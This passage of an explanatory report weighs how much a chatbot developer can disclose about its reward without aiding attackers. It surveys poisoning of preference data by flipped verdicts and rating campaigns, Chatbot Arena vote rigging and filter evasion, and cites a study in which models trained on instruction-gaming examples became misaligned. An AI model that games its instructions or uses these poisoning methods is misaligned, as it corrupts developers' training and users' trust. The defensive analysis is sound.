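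Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 200 poisoned examples, even 100,000 closely matching clean ones raise L to just 12%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

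The experiments broadly followed this pattern. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. About 500 poisoned lists were enough to teach the habit alongside 100,000 clean ones. In a more worrying test, the researchers used examples of a model gaming its instructions, all under a prompt telling it to care only about passing a grading script. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of responses under that prompt were misaligned, which in this test meant harmful or hostile to human interests. The figure rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up four-fifths of the training data.

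These models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned by imitating text, not from ratings, so the effect may not carry over to training on chatbot feedback. If it does, honest ratings of answers about other companies could help a model learn a false claim about one company. A developer who tested suspicious ratings by training a model on them alone might then wrongly conclude that they were safe.

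### From small models to a live chatbot

The experiments show that preference poisoning is feasible, and *LLM Hypnosis* shows that an attacker can do some of it without writing any training responses. There is much less evidence about how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude. The largest models in the preference experiments had 14 billion parameters, and leading chatbots are probably far larger. Greater size did not reliably protect the models that Fu and colleagues tested. In one family, the average effect of the attack rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the largest, while in another family the larger models were more resistant.

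Live products also have defences that Hillel and colleagues acknowledge they could not evaluate. In their experiments, the attacker's ratings went straight into training, and each counted as much as an honest one. A developer might filter ratings by account, or notice that hundreds of them concern the same unlikely claim. Changing the training itself may also help. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that splitting poisoned data among 20 models and having them vote cut one attack's success from 48.9% to 5.73%.

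Live systems also use signals other than ratings, so a false claim that users approve of may still score poorly on accuracy. Developers' predictions of users' ratings can be crude too. Nie and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-up much more readily in some kinds of conversation than in others, so their models could predict ratings from the kind of conversation rather than from the response itself. A few hundred ratings about one claim might have little effect on such a model, or an unpredictable effect.

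An attacker can try more than once to manipulate a live system. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a single round of training doubled the mentions the attacker wanted in most of their experiments, and that further rounds usually added more. The same could happen to a chatbot that learns repeatedly from its users, because each small success would give the attacker more responses to approve. Honest users would also see more of the false answers and could reject them, but none of these experiments included users who reacted to the poisoned model.

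The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* needed to know only that the developer trains on ratings, a level 1 disclosure that OpenAI has already made for ChatGPT. This weakens the claim that keeping weights secret prevents such attacks. But the simulated developer had no filters and used no other signals, so the attacker had little else to learn. If a developer discarded most suspicious ratings, the same 200 ratings might have no effect unless the attacker knew how to get them accepted.

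## How much an attacker needs to know

Secrecy protects a chatbot only if attackers need the hidden information and cannot get it another way. Researchers have tested attackers ranging from people who knew nothing about the system to people who had the entire dataset. None of these studies compared an attacker who knew a chatbot's reward weights with one who didn't, so the evidence about publishing the weights is indirect.

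### Attackers who start with no information

In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who wants software agents to adopt a particular pattern of behaviour. In their model, the agents learn the same task by trial and error, one after another, and the attacker can change the reward that each agent receives. The attacker starts without knowing how the task works or how the agents learn, but can watch what they do and what rewards they earn.

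The attack has a cost at each step:

cost per step = average change to the reward + λ × share of steps on which agents disobey

The number λ represents how much disobedience matters to the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the task at first uses the first few agents to learn about it and then attacks the rest. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that this approach can do almost as well as the best attack by someone who knew everything from the start. The gap comes mainly from the learning phase, and it shrinks as the number of agents grows.

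Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker needs 50 agents to learn enough about the system. That is half of the agents if there are 100 in total, but only 1% if there are 5,000. Publishing the details of the system would let the attacker skip this learning phase, which would help a short attack a lot but a long one very little.

This attacker can change every reward and see the results immediately, and the agents face simple tasks with a fixed list of situations and actions. A chatbot user has far less power, because they can change only their own ratings and have to wait for a new version of the chatbot to see any effect. If the developer updates the chatbot every few months, an attacker gets few chances to learn. Cursor has updated its coding model as often as every five hours, which would give an attacker many more.

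Attackers with little information have also succeeded against language models. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024) reports that users who knew nothing about the model and supplied 1% of the prompts made its responses to a trigger word up to twice as toxic. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* needed to know only that the developer trained on ratings.

### What the weights would add

An attacker who knew the reward weights could judge whether an attack on the ratings is worth attempting. In the earlier example of a business plan with a fatal flaw, the frank response scored 0.9 for helpfulness and the flattering one 0.6. Suppose the attack succeeds completely, so that the predicted user-feedback score is 1 for the flattering response and 0 for the frank one.

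If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and user feedback 0.1, the frank response leads by 0.18 on helpfulness and trails by 0.1 on user feedback, so it still wins and the attack fails. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.3, the frank response leads by 0.12 on helpfulness but trails by 0.3 on user feedback, so the flattering response wins.

Publishing the weight might therefore discourage attackers if it is low and encourage them if it is high. Attackers would still not know how the chatbot's responses score on helpfulness, so they could not tell on which topics the scores were close enough for their ratings to change the outcome. They could also skip the calculation, submit their ratings and see what happened.

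The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared attackers who knew the reward model's internal design with attackers who had to guess it. In simulated robot-control tasks, guessing worked almost as well as knowing. A model's design is different from its reward weights, but the result suggests that attackers don't need some of the technical details that developers keep private.

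### What the dataset would add

The most effective attacks in this research relied on access to the data. Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reverse some verdicts in a set of comparisons but could not change the responses. The attacker wanted the reward model to rank a chosen response above or below the others.

The language-model experiment used 30,000 pairs of answers, each with a verdict on which answer was less harmful. Reversing 0.3% of the verdicts, or about 90, was enough for a 100% success rate, even though the attacker was promoting the response that the clean reward model ranked lowest. The researchers ran this experiment only once because it required so much computing. They also trained a chatbot with a reward model poisoned by reversing 1% of the verdicts. The chatbot gave the attacker's chosen response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

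The dataset was easy to attack because it contained many identical or similar responses. An attacker who found the ones that resembled the target could have a large effect by reversing a few verdicts. Other settings were harder to attack. In two of the three robot tasks, success rates were only slightly above 50% even when the attacker reversed 10% of the verdicts.

Wu and colleagues compared sophisticated methods, which calculate how each verdict affects the trained model, with simple rules that pick the comparisons most similar to the target. The simple rules often worked as well, and sometimes much better. The sophisticated methods needed too much computation to use on the language model, so the 100% result came from simple rules. An attacker with the data therefore doesn't need much mathematical skill.

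The attacker may not need all the data either. In the robot tasks and video games, success fell fairly slowly as Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and change less of the dataset. They did not repeat this test on the language model.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer idea of how much having the dataset helps an attacker. The attacker in the paper wanted a chatbot to give longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by the token. In one version of the attack, the attacker reversed the verdicts in randomly chosen comparisons that the shorter answer had won. A hired annotator, who sees both answers, could do this without inside knowledge. In the other versions, the attacker searched the whole dataset for the most useful verdicts to reverse, while avoiding those that would noticeably damage the chatbot's safety. Every version reversed 5% of the verdicts.

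| How the attacker chose the verdicts | Average answer length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean chatbot's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| At random, where the shorter answer had won | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| From the whole dataset, with the clean reward model | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |
| From the whole dataset, with a public model | 91 | 76% | 8.3% |

Searching the dataset raised the increase in length from about 10 extra tokens to about 23. It also made the attack harder to notice, because random reversals nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. But the attacker with no inside knowledge still had a clear effect. When the researchers reversed only 1% of the verdicts, searching no longer beat random choice on both length and harmfulness.

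Attackers who know even more can reduce the number of verdicts they need to reverse. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has the full dataset and knows the structure of the reward model. Different sets of reversals can have the same combined effect on a reward model, so this attacker can calculate the effects and look for a smaller set.

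Kusaka and colleagues tried to make the attack in *RLHFPoison* work with fewer reversed comparisons. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, they needed 20% to 30% fewer reversals, depending on the model. A 30% reduction would lower the number from about 8,000 to about 5,600. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset with fewer than 4,000. The modified attack was also sometimes weaker. In one case it made answers 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack.

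In their May 2026 work on reversed verdicts, Yang and colleagues also assumed full access to the data. They point out that even with that access, finding the smallest successful set of reversals is computationally hard in general. In their experiments on real preference data, they searched among at most 401 comparisons at a time.

These attackers could all change the data they had studied. If a developer published last year's ratings, attackers could not change them, and the chatbot might already have finished training on them. But the ratings would give attackers a sample of the kind of data the developer is likely to use next. The experiments with partial data suggest that a sample could be useful, especially if users ask similar questions every year.

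### What the reward model would add

Publishing a reward model would let attackers test their plans privately. An attacker who only has access to the live chatbot has to submit suspicious ratings, wait for an update and guess whether the ratings had any effect. With a copy of the model, the attacker could see which responses already score well and which nearly do, and drop unpromising plans without alerting the developer.

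The table above suggests that this advantage may be smaller than it seems. Wang and colleagues first used a reward model trained on the clean data to find verdicts they could reverse without damaging safety. They then replaced it with a public model for detecting harmful content, and the attack worked at least as well. An attacker who has the dataset can also train a reward model on it. Keeping the reward model secret therefore gives little protection if the data is public or a similar model is available.

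Attackers might find it harder to find a substitute for a company's own reward model. Wang and colleagues needed a model that could recognise harmful answers, and many researchers have built one. A model trained on millions of private ratings might reward things that no public model does, such as a certain kind of apology, and attackers would have to discover those preferences before they could exploit them.

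These results support withholding the data and the reward model (level 5) more than withholding the list of signals and their weights (levels 2 and 3). Some attacks work without the list or the weights, but knowing them could make those attacks easier, so the results do not show that publishing the weights is safe.

### What the filtering rules would add

Filters can use the content of a rating or the account that submitted it. Content-based filters did badly in these experiments. Wu and colleagues tried removing statistically unusual comparisons, removing those the reward model fit worst, and adding randomness to protect against false labels. In the language-model experiment, the attack still succeeded nearly every time. Human reviewers would have trouble too, because a malicious rating can look like an unusual but sincere preference.

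Wang and colleagues tried a filter that discarded the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted worst. The share of longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%, probably because the filter also removed honest verdicts that had taught the chatbot to be safe. The filters in both studies provided little protection even though the attackers made no special effort to avoid them, so publishing filters like these would do little to help attackers.

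None of these experiments tested filters based on accounts, which are probably more important for a public chatbot. Publishing such a rule helps attackers more when the rule is easy to comply with. If a developer counts at most five ratings per account per day, an attacker who wants 1,000 ratings counted in a day needs 200 accounts, whether or not they know the rule. But if the developer ignores ratings submitted within two seconds of a response, an attacker who knows the rule can wait three seconds.

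Attackers could try to discover a secret filter by experiment, but raters never learn whether their ratings counted. Their only clue is the behaviour of the next version, which may have changed for many other reasons. Filters that are easy to satisfy (part of level 4) are therefore the most worth keeping secret, even though they reveal much less about a chatbot's design than its reward model does.

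### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers often distrust defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret. Cryptographers still follow this principle, partly because designs leak and partly because outsiders can find mistakes in a public design before an enemy exploits them.

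By this standard, a developer should assume that attackers already know its weights and filters. Former employees know them, and competitors may have guessed them. If a leak would make the chatbot unsafe, the developer has a problem even if it publishes nothing.

The usual reply is that spam and fraud filters have no equivalent of a key. Nobody could try every possible value of a modern cipher key, but an attacker guessing a filter's minimum account age might start with 7, 30 and 90 days. These filters also rely on clues that usually accompany abuse, which abusers can often change. If a bank announced that it checked every transfer above $5,000, thieves would send $4,900. Keeping the limit secret gives the bank some time before thieves work it out, and the bank can change it when they do.

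A developer can combine the two approaches by publishing its method and keeping a random choice secret. For example, it could announce that it closely examines a random 5% of the accounts that submit ratings, without revealing which ones. If a campaign used 200 accounts, the chance that none would be examined is 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 28,000, so knowing the 5% figure would not help the organisers much. However, the examinations would cost money, intrude on the privacy of honest users, and help only if the examiners could recognise a false account.

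### Defences that can be public

Some defences limit the damage even if attackers know exactly how they work. For example, a developer can use ratings only to train the reward model, and not to choose the examples that the chatbot learns to imitate. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, reversing 5% of the verdicts used to train the reward model had almost no effect unless the attacker also poisoned those examples. However, the developer would lose a useful source of information. Meta, for instance, used predicted thumbs-up ratings to help rank examples for training. The separation would also fail against someone with access to both sets of data, such as an employee of a company that supplied them.

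A developer can also calculate how much harm a given number of reversed verdicts could do. In the simplified version of DPO that Yang and colleagues studied, each reversal pushes the model in a fixed direction, and the combined push has a limit:

maximum push = B × √(K + μ × K × (K − 1))

K is the number of reversals, and B is the largest push a single reversal can give. The number μ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two most similar comparisons align. An attack that needs a larger push than this is impossible, no matter what the attacker knows.

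Suppose B is 1 and the attacker can reverse 100 verdicts. If the comparisons all push in unrelated directions, μ is 0 and the maximum push is 10. If μ is 0.1, the maximum is about 33, and if μ is 1, it is 100. Varied feedback is therefore harder to exploit than repetitive feedback, which fits Wu and colleagues' success with a dataset full of similar responses. However, a single pair of near-duplicates brings μ close to 1, and a large collection of ratings will almost certainly contain one. The developer also has to decide in advance which attacks to check for.

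*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a training method for the same simplified setting. The developer estimates K, the largest number of verdicts an attacker could have reversed, and removes the K comparisons that would have the greatest effect if reversed, whether or not anyone has reversed them. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. An attacker cannot hide a comparison from this method by reversing its verdict, because the effect is the same size in either direction.

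The researchers proved a limit on the damage from any set of up to K reversals. For the reversals that survive the removal, the limit is:

remaining push ≤ K × δ / (N − K)

N is the number of comparisons, and δ is the largest effect among those left after the developer removes the strongest. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 have an effect of 2 each and the rest have an effect of 0.5 each. An attacker who reversed the 100 strongest could push the model by up to 0.2 on average. If the developer removed those 100 first, reversing 100 of the rest could push it by at most 0.056.

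Removing honest comparisons also changes the model. In this example, the proof limits the change from the removal alone only to 0.25, which is more than the attack could have caused. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the defence is not guaranteed to do more good than harm.

The team tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, after reversing 30% of the verdicts. They measured how far each model's choices had moved from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the greatest effect, the distance was 0.155 without the defence and 0.018 with it. When the attacker chose reversals to produce a particular model, the best version of the defence reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that comparison, both models also had an additional safeguard that kept them close to their starting point.

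A 30% attack is much larger than most developers would expect. In tests with smaller attacks, the method sometimes did more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess K correctly. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if K is too high, the method discards or weakens too much honest data.

Attackers of a live chatbot can change their plans after each update. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated limits on the damage such attackers can cause. They assumed that the attacker could observe the whole training process, because a well-informed attacker might be able to work out hidden details from the model's answers. This assumption is close to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should be secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key.

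Their method chooses training settings that make the following total as small as possible:

ordinary error + κ × worst-case damage

The developer sets κ according to how concerned it is about an attack. A higher value protects the model better but usually makes it less accurate when nobody is attacking. Bose and colleagues tested the method on simple image classifiers with 1% to 5% poisoned data, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limit. They also applied it to a basic reward model that scored answers for helpfulness and correctness. The method requires an estimate of the share of feedback that comes from attackers, and they have not extended it to the large neural networks that chatbots use.

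Another approach is to combine ratings so that people have no reason to lie. Wang and colleagues mention an obstacle, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It implies that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no single voter always decides the result, some voters will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

There are exceptions when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose five users state how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average and the median are both 5. If the user who wants 8 claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what that user wants, but the median stays at 5. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under the median rule, as long as each user prefers results closer to their own ideal.

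The median ignores how strongly people feel, and it works this well only when the choice lies on a single scale. It also depends on each person having only one account. If the user who wants 8 creates four more accounts that give the same answer, the median becomes 8. The rule also does not protect against a large group of real users who want something the developer considers harmful, because none of them has to lie.

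## Rating campaigns in systems open to the public

A few public rating systems have disclosed far more than ChatGPT. Meta told users of a research chatbot that it would train on their ratings, and later released the ratings. Chatbot Arena publishes its scoring method and many past votes. The social network X publishes the algorithm and data behind Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts. Evidence from these systems includes real users' behaviour, but most figures on organised manipulation come from simulations.

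### BlenderBot's public ratings

In August 2022 Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) announced that Meta would retrain the bot on users' conversations and ratings, and described how Meta planned to filter out malicious raters. That description made this a level 4 disclosure. The disclosure reached level 5 the next year, when Meta released the ratings.

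Users of Meta's chatbot could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. In an early trial, they liked 4% of the largest version's messages and disliked about 3%. Meta then had paid online crowdworkers judge a sample of rated messages from a smaller version. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and a single objection counted as a dislike, which made agreement with users' likes harder to reach.

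In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used a majority vote instead and analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users rated at least one message. Crowdworkers judged 89.7% of liked messages good, compared with 82.5% of messages that nobody had rated, so a like gave little information about quality. Dislikes were more informative, since crowdworkers judged only 38.4% of the messages that users had marked as off topic good.

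About 30% of users tried to trick Meta's chatbot or sent it toxic messages. This was much less common in a small trial before the launch, when Meta recruited users through advertisements. After press coverage and social media posts, many people came to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. The publicity probably attracted hostile users, but it's impossible to tell from the data how much the announcement about training on ratings contributed.

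Most of these users do not seem to have sabotaged the ratings. In hostile conversations, people liked 1.5% of the bot's messages, compared with 2.6% in ordinary ones. Crowdworkers judged 80.9% of those liked messages to be good, slightly more than the 76.6% of unrated messages in the same conversations. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback was probably genuine, even in hostile conversations.

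To filter out individual trolls, Meta trained a model on some of the ratings, used it to predict the rest, and discarded ratings from users who disagreed with the predictions too often. Shuster and colleagues report tests of several such filters on an artificial benchmark, in which a model learned to recognise unsafe messages from labels that users supplied. The model made errors 4% of the time when all the users were honest and 31% of the time when half were trolls. The best filter reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%, and removing every troll would have reduced it to 8%.

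Trolls who lie about everything are fairly easy to recognise, but a campaign might lie in only one direction. In the full description of the benchmark, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), trolls who marked every unsafe message as safe but labelled safe ones correctly still raised the error rate to 21%.

Filtering BlenderBot's real user ratings raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%, so either few ratings were malicious or the filter missed many that were. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, although the test favoured it because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. Adding the filtered user ratings raised this only to 89.2%. A developer with good paid judgements may therefore lose little by giving public ratings a low weight, which would also limit the effect of a rating campaign.

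A campaign could probably have evaded this filter. Suppose the filter discards all ratings from any user who disagrees with the model's predictions more than 40% of the time (an invented threshold). A campaigner gives 16 sincere ratings, 3 of which differ from the predictions, and 4 ratings that serve the campaign, all of which differ. That is 7 out of 20, or 35%, so the filter keeps every rating. An organiser who knew the threshold could tell volunteers how many sincere ratings to add. Neither BlenderBot paper reports an organised campaign, but a filter that checks each user separately could easily miss one.

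### Rigging Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It calculates each model's score from the votes with the same formula that reward models use. Developers advertise high rankings, so they and their supporters have a reason to cheat.

To vote for a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple program that used word counts to identify most models' answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on past votes, an attacker usually needed fewer than 1,000 votes to move a leading model by one place. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, but would have required about 206,000 prompts because the site chooses models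 at random and the attacker's target seldom appears.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can affect a third model's rank. Suppose an attacker wants to promote model T, which ranks just below model B. If B appears against model C, a vote for C lowers B's score and may let T overtake it. The attacker can therefore use nearly every comparison, including those without T.

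Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on a copy of Arena built from about 1.7 million past votes. A few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank, but large gains took many more. With 20,000 rigged votes, the new methods raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gains by only about one place.

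One of their experiments comes close to measuring the marginal effect of disclosure. It used 25 models and compared attackers who had different information. The table shows how many places each target model rose or fell.

| Attacker's strategy | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rigging | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Votes only when the target appears | +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
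| Uses the published scores | +2 | +3 | +2 | +4 |
| Uses the full record of past votes | +5 | +4 | +3 | +9 |

Access to the published scores helped the attacker raise the target model by about one extra place, and access to the record of past votes added two or three more. The true benefit of this information may be larger, because Min and colleagues assumed that the least informed attacker always recognised the target, while the others sometimes made mistakes. The results support the distinction between publishing a summary and publishing the underlying data (level 5). They also show that an attacker with neither could still improve a model's rank.

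### Arena's defences

Arena already limited how many votes a user could cast, blocked bots, looked for suspicious voting patterns and discarded votes when an answer revealed its model's name. After researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, it began adding logins and a further test to distinguish people from bots. The cost of an attack is roughly:

cost = number of accounts × price per account + number of actions × price per action + cost of recognising the models

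*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* estimates that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440 in total, nearly all of it for the program that recognises models. It estimates that a rule against reusing prompts would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to train the program again for every new prompt. For the attack that needs 3,127 votes, the rule would add about $6,900 if it applied only to prompts that led to a vote, and about $450,000 if it applied to all 206,000 prompts. Attackers would have to pay this even if they knew the rule, so the site could safely publish it.

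Publishing the rankings did weaken another defence. The researchers designed a test that flags users whose votes differ from those of typical users. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but attackers could avoid it by voting according to the public rankings instead. The proposed remedy was to show users slightly altered rankings, so that anyone who copied them would make detectable mistakes. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the rankings less useful to honest readers.

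Min and colleagues also found ways around their own defences. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of one attack's gains, but an attacker could avoid suspension by varying the votes. The test for unusual voting detected the attacker who used past votes, but when that attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

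They also tried discarding votes that contradicted a confident prediction. Even when they discarded every vote against a model with a predicted chance of winning above 70%, the best attacks gained about six places. This filter also removes honest votes, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time. A chatbot developer who discarded surprising ratings might miss a real change in users' opinions.

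### Manipulation and mistakes found in Arena's data

All of this rigging took place in simulations. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. An anonymous bettor claims to have made thousands of dollars by betting on the rankings and using automated votes to change them. Arena replied that it had protections against such attacks and that attackers might not notice when it discarded their votes. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether the bettor's votes counted.

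In the best-documented case of gaming, the developer Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its rules. No voter had to cheat, because Meta had fitted the model to voters' sincere preferences.

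Outsiders then used public and scraped data to look for other problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on Arena before it released Llama 4. Developers could test several versions and publish only the best score, which exaggerates quality even if every vote is honest. For example, if 27 versions are equally good but each score has a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

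The paper also found that Arena showed closed models more often than open ones. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed some of the paper's claims. It wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience. Without the data, the policy would have been harder for outsiders to challenge and for Arena to defend.

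The Decoder reports that researchers could change which model came first on some ranking sites by removing 0.003% of the ratings, or three in every 100,000. Attackers can't delete other people's votes, so this figure isn't the share of fake votes they would need to rig a ranking. But it shows that a small amount of manipulation, or a few careless voters, could decide a close contest.

Arena's votes can now affect training as well as rankings. In October, Arena (2026) described how it had trained image generators on 5 million votes from its users, combined with scores for meeting explicit criteria. One of the generators reached second place on Arena's own image rankings. If attackers had rigged some of those votes, the models could have learned the attackers' preferences.

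### Community Notes

Community Notes has a different defence against campaigns. Contributors write notes to correct or add context to posts on X, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. X does not simply count the votes. Its algorithm looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, and its basic formula is:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

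The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, and the note's score measures the approval that remains. X's published rules have generally required a score of about 0.40 for a note to appear. In a simplified version with two equal and opposite camps, the score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the baseline. If the baseline is 0.4 and nine of ten raters in each camp find a note helpful, the note scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and appears.

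If 100 more supporters from the first camp approve the note, that camp's approval rises from 90% to 99%, but the score rises only to about 0.55, so a large campaign on one side achieves little. Blocking the note is much easier. If three more members of the second camp reject it, that camp's approval falls to 9 out of 13, or 69%, the score drops just below 0.40, and the note disappears.

Publishing the algorithm helps a campaign by showing that approval from the other side is valuable. Suppose everyone in the first camp supports a note and all ten raters in the second camp reject it, giving it a score of 0.1. Fifteen campaign accounts that passed as members of the second camp could raise the score to 0.4. But these accounts would first have to rate other notes as that camp does, which would help the campaign's opponents. X also requires contributors to have a verified phone number and an account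 at least six months old.

Openness has also let outsiders check whether the system works. Researchers have used the public data to show that most proposed notes never appear, often because too few people with different viewpoints agree on them. X can't dismiss this criticism by saying that outsiders lack the data.

A chatbot developer would have trouble copying this approach. Many people rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot response, so the developer would have to group similar responses. The method would also do little to prevent flattery, because people on both sides of a political dispute may enjoy hearing that they are right, and their separate thumbs-ups would look like broad agreement.

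### The #keep4o protests

When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users missed the older model's warmth and protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT‑4o for paying customers. Users protested again when the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

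These users had a common goal and a way to organise, but there is no documented case of them coordinating thumbs ratings to influence training. Their known methods were public, such as posts, petitions and threats to cancel subscriptions, and these worked in August 2025 without any knowledge of OpenAI's reward. Ratings would also have been a poor way to save the model, because they can't stop a company from withdrawing it. At most, they could have made its successors behave more like it.

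If the protesters had organised a rating campaign, whether it was manipulation would have depended partly on what they did. If thousands of people who preferred warm answers had agreed to rate more often and had rated each response sincerely, they would have been expressing a real preference. Customers have few other ways to influence a chatbot's behaviour. Companies also encourage people to rate responses, and it would be odd to call the ratings legitimate only when each person acts alone.

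The campaign would have misled the developer about the answers if participants had given a thumbs-down to every GPT‑5 answer, including ones they found useful, or about how many people held an opinion if participants had each used several accounts. A good test is whether each person would have given the same rating without the campaign.

Even a sincere campaign can harm other users. OpenAI made GPT‑4o too flattering in April 2025, and a reward shaped by the model's admirers might bring some of that behaviour back for people who never asked for it. A developer can reasonably reduce the influence of an unusually active group without accusing it of cheating, much as a pollster adjusts a survey in which too many respondents come from one city.

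### How few accounts a campaign needs

Rating campaigns can be powerful because most people never rate anything. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million responses a day and 0.1% of them receive a reaction, about the rate at which users of Meta's assistant gave hearts. That makes 10,000 reactions. If 500 campaign accounts rate 20 responses each, they add another 10,000 and supply half the total. The campaign's share is:

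share = (accounts × ratings per account) / (accounts × ratings per account + honest ratings)

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute helps a great deal. If the developer counts only one rating per account per day, the campaign supplies 500 of 10,500 ratings, or about 5%. This assumes that the 10,000 honest reactions come from 10,000 different people. If they come from 4,000 people, the limit also removes 6,000 honest ratings, and the campaign's share is 11%.

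| Situation | Honest ratings counted | Campaign ratings counted | Campaign's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| One rating per account | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| One rating per account, on a topic that makes up 1% of responses | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| No limit, but users rate 4.5% of responses | 450,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

A limit isn't enough by itself because a campaign that concentrates on one topic competes only with the honest ratings of that topic, as the third row shows. The theory of collective action points to a similar risk with rare signals. A developer could check for sudden increases in ratings on a topic, although a news event would also cause them.

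The last row uses the rate at which people rated BlenderBot's messages. Persuading more honest users to give ratings would dilute a campaign, even if the campaigners knew about it. A developer could also ask randomly chosen users for ratings and ignore all other ratings. If the chatbot has 5 million users, 500 campaign accounts would make up about 0.01% of those invited. Even if every invited campaigner responded and only 5% of the other invited users did, the campaign would supply about 0.2% of the ratings. This method still depends on keeping attackers from creating huge numbers of accounts.

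These weaknesses exist whether or not the developer publishes anything, but disclosure could help a campaign direct its effort. Suppose the volunteers behind the 500 accounts don't know which of four signals the developer uses, so they divide their 10,000 reactions equally among all four. If only one signal counts and there is no limit per account, they supply 2,500 of 12,500 counted ratings, or 20%. If the developer names the signal, they can use all 10,000 reactions on it and supply 50%. Disclosure therefore raises the campaign's share by 30 percentage points in this example. The increase would be much smaller if volunteers could use all four signals on every response, which might take them only a few extra seconds.

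## Partial, delayed and auditor-only disclosure

A developer can publish only some details of the reward it uses to train a chatbot, publish them after the reward has changed, or show them only to an auditor. Companies and regulators have used all three approaches, though mostly for other kinds of information. A good compromise would let the public check how much users' approval shapes a chatbot while giving little help to rivals or to people who organize rating campaigns or poison the training data.

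### Publishing weights without filters

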